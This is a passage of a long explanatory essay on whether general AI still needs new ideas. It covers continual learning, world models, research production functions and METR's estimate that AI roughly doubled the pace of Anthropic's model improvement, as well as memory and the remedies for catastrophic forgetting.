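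He and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. For example, an assistant can't learn from its training set what its user is worried about today.

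The obvious difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm, which he and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in 2024, regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that it always has fresh ones to learn with. This prevents a related failure, in which a network trained for a long time gradually loses the ability to learn. Solving forgetting also requires keeping old knowledge intact, so Sutton's cure is still a prediction. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

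Javed rejects the shortcut of training agents on artificial data, because people have to decide which data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what to simulate. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulators, with good results. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep correcting the simulators, and that agents should build and correct their own. A simulator that an agent builds from experience is very close to LeCun's world model, so the two men may be working on parts of the same missing idea.

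David Silver, another of Sutton's students, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which will also train systems on experience instead of human data. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Hassabis, whose company built AlphaZero, says it is not yet clear whether such methods will work in the messier real world.

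### Learning from less

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that AI had now returned to "the age of research again, just with big computers". He said that models generalise far worse than people do, and that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. He has not said publicly how to fix this weakness, so it is unclear from his remarks whether the solution is one idea or several.

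Driving illustrates the weakness. The reporter for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, perhaps 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. Its cars probably didn't need all those miles to learn to drive, and they have to meet a higher standard than a new driver, but the gap is still enormous.

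François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC puzzles, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to pursue program synthesis, in which a system looks for a short program that explains a few examples. Given that 2 becomes 5, 3 becomes 7 and 10 becomes 21, it should find "double the number and add one", which then works for any number. The number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length, so Chollet proposes having a neural network guess which pieces are worth trying while an exact search checks the results. This would combine two existing methods, though it is not yet clear whether it can work on problems less tidy than puzzles.

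Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, also wants to bring symbols back. He compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however tightly it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a changing graph of concepts, so the system can add concepts after training. In an early demonstration, the system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet structured like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar.

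### Billions of dollars on different answers

Investors have put large sums into these ideas:

| Company | Main idea | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict representations | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning from experience | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
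| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models combined with symbols | $13.5 million |

These investments total more than $3.3 billion. Marcus predicted in early 2023 that a substantial part of AI research would look beyond language models within five years, and the investments suggest he was at least partly right. But only about 0.4% of the money went to the approach he favours, which combines neural networks with symbols.

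The money is weak evidence that any of the ideas will work. AMI Labs has no plans to generate revenue, and Ineffable has no product. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model "to raise funding". Oliver Cameron of Odyssey compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The comparison is fairly hopeful because GPT-2's successors improved quickly, but they trained on text that already existed. World models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, so startups are now paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

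### A suspicious student or a whole field

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2017 that the future depended on a graduate student who was deeply suspicious of everything he had said. He had begun to doubt backpropagation, the training method he helped make standard, and thought researchers might have to start again. If he was right, the missing idea could come from a single dissertation.

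LeCun thinks it is absurd to expect a team of ten working in secret to produce general AI within a few years. He argues that a hard problem needs a whole community to exchange and criticise ideas, and that researchers who don't publish easily fool themselves. He adds that any problem a group can solve in secret was probably not very difficult. That makes his claim hard to test, because he could say that any problem solved in secret must have been easy.

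Hinton and LeCun can both be right, because the person who finds an idea rarely has the means to show that it works. LeCun imagines a poor doctoral student in a remote part of the world who has a good idea but no way to test it on a large dataset. The student publishes it, someone with more resources tries it, and eventually the idea changes an industry. LeCun says this process can take five to thirty years, and that deep learning took that long.

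That is compatible with Marcus's view that good ideas spread in months, because the two are describing different stages. LeCun also recalls that nearly every mobile speech recogniser used neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers showing that they improved recognition. The long wait comes before there is a convincing result, and adoption is fast afterwards. Cheaper computing should shorten that wait. *Foom and Doom 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a training run using perhaps as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and should cost about $30,000 in five years. A student still can't afford that, but a company with a billion dollars could pay for 5,000 such runs today.

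### People have thought so before

Researchers have often believed they already had the main idea. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which treated every problem as a search through possible solutions that the program could check. LeCun says Newell and Simon had not realised how quickly the number of possible solutions grows. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and one visiting 20 cities has about 60 million billion. In the same decade the New York Times called Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

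In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that AGI hasn't been built because no project has yet had both the right theory and enough money. They then list twelve abilities they consider essential and recommend a design of their own. Booch remarked that the designers of cognitive architectures, himself included, all think they have found the right one.

These failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have the last idea. They are weaker evidence that many ideas are missing, because the perceptron turned out to be a good start. Today's language models are built from its descendants, though getting there took more than half a century of better training methods and faster computers, far longer than Rosenblatt's admirers expected.

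Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a fundamentally new approach could arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here the thing that lasts is the period without a comparable discovery. If the last one came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). He dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, which gives these waits from 2026:

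| Size of the missing idea | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the first column because many people expect general AI to take about three to five years without any new approach. The last column supports Booch just as well, since the same rule gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years, about an intellectual generation, for one idea as important as the transformer. If two such ideas are missing and the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within three years falls to about 6%. Alexander expects a shorter wait than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate. But his own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010.

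His stronger argument is that the leading companies now have the computers to train a new kind of system at full size almost immediately after its discovery. ChatGPT, by contrast, appeared five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time building larger models. He thinks the companies probably won't risk training a new kind of system while larger language models keep improving, but that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had.

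This works best for an idea that can use the same chips and data. World models will need video that people are only now recording. An agent that learns from experience, as Sutton wants, would also have to wait to see the results of its actions. One that treated patients might need months to find out whether a treatment had worked, and having a thousand copies treat a thousand patients at once would not shorten the wait.

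## The case that AI systems will do the remaining research themselves

Booch and Marcus both pictured people finding the missing ideas. The third view is that AI systems will do much of that work, improving today's methods and inventing new ones where today's fall short. People who hold this view can accept Booch's estimate of how much research remains and still reject his dates. Their case depends on the research speed-up, which is how many years' worth of progress, at the past rate, researchers now make in one calendar year. At a speed-up of ten, an intellectual generation of research that would have taken 30 years takes three.

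### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. He said general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better, because computing kept getting cheaper. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what strong players know. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton recommended search and learning, the two kinds of method that seemed to keep improving with more computing power.

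If Rich Sutton was right in "The Bitter Lesson", Booch's plan to design the parts of a mind and then connect them may repeat the old mistake of building in human ideas about how thinking works. Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week that people still contributed a great deal. The convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images, worked so well partly because its designers had built in the fact that a cat looks the same in any corner of a picture.

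The essay also supports language models less than people often assume, and Sutton is now building a different kind of system. The history he recounts is a good reason to bet on methods that improve with more computing power, but a person had to invent each of those methods. The third group expects AI to take over the inventing too.

### Better AI does more research

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion" (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly expects that current trends, if they continue far enough and with enough computing power, would lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor. The company adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

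Better AI doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Economists describe the balance with a research production function:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

- **A** is the quality of AI software, measured by how much a fixed amount of computing can do with it. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- **L** is the amount of research labour, and **c** is a constant that sets the units.
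- **λ** (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- **φ** (phi) shows how past discoveries affect new ones. A negative value means that the easy ideas have gone and progress slows. A value between 0 and 1 means that earlier discoveries help, but not enough for a constant number of researchers to keep A growing by the same percentage every year.

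While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire them. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A. Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k · A^(λ+φ),

where k combines the constants. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k · A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the sum is exactly 1, the doublings come at regular intervals. Below 1, the loop still runs but fades, and each doubling takes longer.

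The difference soon becomes large. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, then take this long:

| λ + φ | The tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.5 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 4 years 9 months | 25 years |

In the first row, the equation reaches infinity after about six years, so it must break down before then. It can still describe the years before it breaks down.

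### Whether the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, tried to find out which case holds. They assumed the amount of hardware stays fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

They could compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown, without measuring λ and φ separately. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software eventually improves at λ/(1−φ) times that rate. This ratio, usually called r, is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1 (as long as φ is below 1). For example, the computing needed to run the best image-recognition programs fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 30 months over the same period, r would be 2.

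Eth and Davidson concluded from several such comparisons that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In their model, the loop would then overcome diminishing returns. The first systems able to automate all AI research could produce much better ones within months, using the same chips.

The weak point is the measure of effort, for which Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers. Those researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments, the ratio overstates the researchers' contribution, and the true r could be below 1. Efficiency at one task, such as labelling photographs, is also an imperfect measure of progress towards autonomous AI.

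### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the present speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave it unusual access to prepare *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

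The evaluators saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the models themselves.

METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies, and most of these estimates fit the data about equally well.

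The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

Based on all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If so, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at about 1.2 times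 its past rate. One employee told METR that the biggest reason for the speed-up was probably hiring.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". They cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks, which someone estimating λ and φ would most want to see. Publishing the redacted material might not settle the question, though, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

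An earlier disclosure was also slightly misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

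### A better tool or a loop

Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, distinguishes a feedback loop, in which each model speeds up work on the next and the pace of research keeps rising, from a better research tool, which raises the pace to a new level where it stays. Doubling the pace of research doesn't show that the feedback loop has started, because the gain could come from a better tool alone.

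METR thought the newest unreleased models "make a permanent slope change look more plausible than a one-time jump". It saw no clear evidence in the index that the pace was still increasing, but wrote that some of the redacted evidence made a continuing increase more plausible. So the public data favour the view that AI is a better tool for researchers over the view that it is speeding up its own development in a loop, and any evidence for such a loop is mostly unpublished.

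One of Zinner's two examples of a small loop comes from Anthropic. Its engineers went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, too many for the system that stored and queued them. Claude helped build a replacement, while seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change. AI had caused the congestion and then helped clear it, though this only kept the work moving and didn't directly improve a model.

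In the second example, better tools did lead to a better model. Researchers let a small language model retry training tasks it had failed, with better prompts, tools and rules. They trained it on the successful attempts and then tested it without the extra help. Its success rate on a set of app-based tasks rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after ordinary training. But people designed the process, and it ran for only one cycle.

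### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research and development is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the results as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company started with about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

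By one estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is striking even if the graders, which were themselves versions of Claude, were somewhat generous. But if the 26% no longer took any human time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further speed-up would have to come from the tasks that people still lead with AI's help.

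In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones. They may be harder, since companies have good reason to hand over the easiest tasks first.

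OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. It reports that the company met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

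### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because researchers also need computing power. Kwa (2026), in notes that give his own view and not METR's, started from Anthropic's figure that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, then under a standard economic model their total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level.

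He then used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45.

With no extra computing, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make research only 1.8 times as fast. By the same formula, doubling the speed of research would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Kwa's own figure may be too high, because AI often writes more lines of code than a job needs. If its code is nearly twice as long as necessary, the researchers' speed-up falls to about 2. The figure may also be too low, because he assumed that AI gave no help with thinking, reading or planning experiments.

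Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result and got a much larger number. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. A model's capability grows partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because they find better algorithms. If each used to supply half the growth, doubling the growth rate while computing power grows as before requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times.

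Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments get no extra computing, a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the increase. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Cotra therefore puts the present labour speed-up at around 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

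In Anthropic's informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, as Kwa recalls, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates.

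### Thirty years of work

Suppose that 30 years of research remain at the past rate, about an intellectual generation. If METR's central estimate applied to all of it and never changed, the work would take 15 years. If the speed-up starts at 2 and doubles every year, the progress made after T years is

∫₀ᵀ 2 · 2ᵗ dt = 2(2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2.

This reaches 30 when T is about 3.5 years, by which time research is going 23 times as fast as in the past.

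Some of the work may be impossible to speed up. If this is true of 30% of a 30-year total, that part still takes nine years. The other 21 years' worth takes 2.1 years at ten times the past rate, for a total of about 11 years if the two parts are done one after the other.

| Speed-up | Time for 30 years of work |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.3 | 23 years |
| Stays at 1.4 | 21 years |
| Stays at 2 | 15 years |
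| Stays at 3 | 10 years |
| Starts at 2, doubles over one year, then stays at 4 | 8 years |
| Starts at 2 and doubles every year | 3.5 years |
| 10 for most of the work, none for 30% of it | 11 years |

METR's range for the present pace therefore allows 10 to 23 years, even without further acceleration. A generation of research will pass in three or four years only if the speed-up keeps growing and almost all the work benefits from it. In the last row, making AI researchers infinitely fast would save only another two years.

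Continued doubling would take a great deal of labour. On Cotra's assumptions, with algorithms and computing each supplying half of past growth, a fourfold speed-up would take 49 times the original labour, and a 23-fold speed-up about 2,000 times. Neither figure accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. That much labour may be attainable, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips can support. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers now. But those copies would compete with their own experiments for chips.

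### New ideas and well-specified tasks

All these calculations assume that all research moves at the same speed. METR measured how quickly models improve on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Nobody has shown that progress is also twice as fast on the ideas autonomous AI may still need, such as a way to learn for years without forgetting.

Benchmark gains can look larger than they are. In late 2025, when a panel of experts forecast the best score on a set of 15 hard programming problems, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five. A comment on FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the best single score rose fivefold, but the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose only from three to five.

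The companies report more progress on carrying out research than on directing it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage Kwa quotes, that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described "signs of life".

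Faster execution can still help people find new ideas. An Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments nobody used to attempt, because each took a day or two to set up, now take almost no effort. Zinner reports that another said colleagues had found very promising directions by giving AI agents ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. Quick tests reduce the time researchers lose on wrong ideas, but they help less when nobody has yet thought of the right idea to test, which is Roitblat's worry about insight. If Booch is right that researchers keep discovering problems they didn't know they had, faster experiments should at least reveal those problems sooner.

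In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. People often cite this result against forecasts that general AI will arrive soon, but the survey is now old for this field. Since then AI systems have proved new mathematical theorems and, according to METR's time-horizon measurements, begun to complete much longer tasks on their own.

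Specialists have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The median expert on the FRI panel forecast that the best AI would score 14% on the hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

General AI could arrive within a few years without proving the AAAI respondents wrong, because the question was about scaling alone. Companies have changed their training methods as well as enlarging their models, and the third group expects AI to invent further methods.

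### Chips, training runs and waiting

Eth and Davidson examined two obstacles that would remain even if AI systems were excellent researchers. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. If a training run takes four months, a company training one generation after another can complete only three a year, however quickly its researchers think.

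They think more efficient algorithms could get round both obstacles. Experiments and training runs would need less computing, so a company could do more of them or finish them sooner. This is plausible, but a company can't use the same saving twice. If an algorithm halves the computing needed for training, and the company uses that saving to train a model twice as large, the run takes just as long as before.

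The METR assessment partly changed Davidson's mind. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published a week later, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that a doubling of the pace from extra labour rules out the strictest version of the computing bottleneck, in which extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The bottleneck could still appear later. He thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he used to, but considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely. He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

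Davidson also mentions algorithms that researchers can discover only by training larger models than before. If much of past progress came from these, software can't improve much faster than hardware. For now, hardware is growing. Kwa estimates that the computing available for AI triples every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would multiply total research input by about 1.6 each year, even if researchers got no faster.

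*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted, however, and a year is a short period to judge by. If progress never accelerates beyond the initial gain from full automation, Davidson expects it to go two to three times as fast as now. Based on METR's estimate of the present pace, that would be four to six times the past rate, so work that would take 30 years at the past rate would take five to seven and a half years after full automation.

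Growth may be the hardest ability to speed up, because testing whether an assistant can keep learning from its owner for five years takes five years unless researchers can simulate that period. Without simulation, a promising design could take months to invent and years to test. If AI systems can reliably simulate how a person's life and needs change, the share of work that nobody can speed up may be well below 30%.

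## Whether memory, growth, symbolic reasoning and autonomy are still missing

When Booch and Marcus compared their lists in early 2023, AI systems had memory, growth, symbolic reasoning and autonomy only in weak forms, if at all. Some of these abilities have since advanced much more than others.

### Memory

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the distance to general AI with the kinds of test that psychologists give people. They define general AI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their scale awards up to 10% for each of ten abilities, so a system that scores 100% would be general AI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

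| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

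To test storage, an examiner tells the system something and asks about it a day or more later. The questions cover the name of a person it met the day before, the ending of a draft novel and the balance sheet format agreed on in a discussion earlier that week, among other things. Both models scored zero. The project website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the results lists only these two models, so there is no comparable score for the systems of late 2026.

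The total may also hide how much a zero matters. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let quick reactions make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the geometric mean to the same results. This multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single zero brings GPT-5's result down to zero. Raising only its memory storage score, to half the maximum, would lift the ordinary average from 57% to 62% and the geometric mean from 0% to 57%. The geometric mean is the fairer measure for a system meant to work as somebody's assistant for a year, but the ordinary average is fairer for one that translates documents, which needs little lasting memory.

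Engineers have three ways to give a model memory without changing the model itself. For example, a bakery owner might tell an AI bookkeeper in March that the flour supplier sends every invoice twice and that the bakery should pay only once.

The AI can follow the instruction while that message is in the context window. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words of English. If the job adds 50,000 words of invoices, emails and the AI's own working each day, the window fills up in 15 working days. A longer window takes a lot of computation because the standard design compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

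An external store keeps old messages in a database. When a new invoice arrives, a search program finds the passages that seem most relevant and copies them into the context window. This costs little and can retrieve messages from years ago, but only if the search finds them. If the supplier changes its name, a search for the new name may miss the owner's instruction.

The AI can also write notes for itself, such as "the second flour invoice is a duplicate", and read them at the start of each session. Coding agents often keep such notes in a file about a project's conventions and unfinished work. The notes are much shorter than a full record because the agent chooses what to write down, but it may leave out something that matters later. If it writes down a wrong rule, it may follow that rule in every session until someone notices.

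Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searches as "capability contortions" that disguise a missing ability. Reynolds similarly writes that models use them to "fake persistence". But if a family doctor checks a patient's file before prescribing and finds a past bad reaction to a drug, the patient is as well protected as if the doctor had remembered it. Good records could also supply much of what the 2019 roadmap called for in a health assistant.

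A doctor who has practised for twenty years has a file on every patient and also better judgement about patients she has never met. The bakery's AI has only its notes, which let it apply the rule about flour invoices. A year of bookkeeping has not made it better at recognising odd invoices in general, and if someone deletes the notes, it loses what it learned.

The main work left on memory is getting systems to store the right information and retrieve it when it's needed. Better search and better-trained note-taking can probably do a lot of this. Getting systems to improve with practice is harder because it requires changing the model's weights.

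### Growth

Changing the weights is easy, and engineers do it whenever they train a model. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers curable. A network with only two weights can show how it happens.

Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights at 1. Engineers then train it on a new task, answering 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would have solved both tasks, but training did not find those weights because the new examples contained no information about the old task.

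The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Training must then satisfy both tasks, and it arrives at 3 and −1. For a large language model, engineers can replay only a small sample of the original text and must guess which skills are at risk.

Another remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made this popular in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). In the small network, if a penalty on moving the weights counts as much as the error on the new task, w₁ stops halfway, at 2. The network then outputs 2 on the new task and 3 on the old one, each off by one, so it forgets less of the old task but doesn't fully learn the new one.

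Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition, called an adapter. A layer of a language model might have a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers. A common type of adapter represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting to new experience.

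An experiment from the same month suggests that an ordinary adapter would not be enough. Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), used a model with a large table of memory slots, of which any piece of text activates only a few. When they taught it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. They then checked how well it still answered an older set of general questions:

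| How the model learned the new facts | Fall in its score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| Training an adapter | 71% |
| Training selected memory slots | 11% |

The model trained on selected slots learned as many new facts as the others. This is a large improvement, but an assistant that learns every day would repeat this training hundreds of times. If each round lowered the remaining score by 11%, the model would keep only 31% of its original score after ten rounds. Later rounds might do less damage, but a good result after one round isn't enough to show that the model would retain its abilities over many.

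Other recent methods change what the model learns from. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples written by someone else, even when both teach the new task equally well. They attribute this to the model learning from its own attempts, which tends to lead to a solution close to what it already does. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model a demonstration in its context window and trained the same model to behave that way without the demonstration. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This method could connect memory with growth, since an agent might work from its notes during the day and train them into its weights overnight.

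Some deployed systems learn lastingly from their work, but only in narrow jobs. In September 2025, Cursor described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data from all its users on which suggestions they accept, and releases new versions several times a day. Sutton and Hassabis both pointed out in 2026 that the leading general models still do not learn like this after release.

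Letting a general model learn from every user also has risks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users in 2016 and was repeating racist abuse within a day, so the company withdrew it. It would be worse if an assistant put one customer's secrets into weights shared with other customers. Giving each customer a separate adapter would avoid that, but then someone would have to check that each of millions of slightly different models was still safe.

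Companies instead collect what they learn from one model's work and use it to train the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so a lesson could reach users within months, though only if engineers choose to include it. This may be good enough for skills that many users share, such as a new programming language, but it won't help with what a bookkeeper should learn from a year at one bakery.

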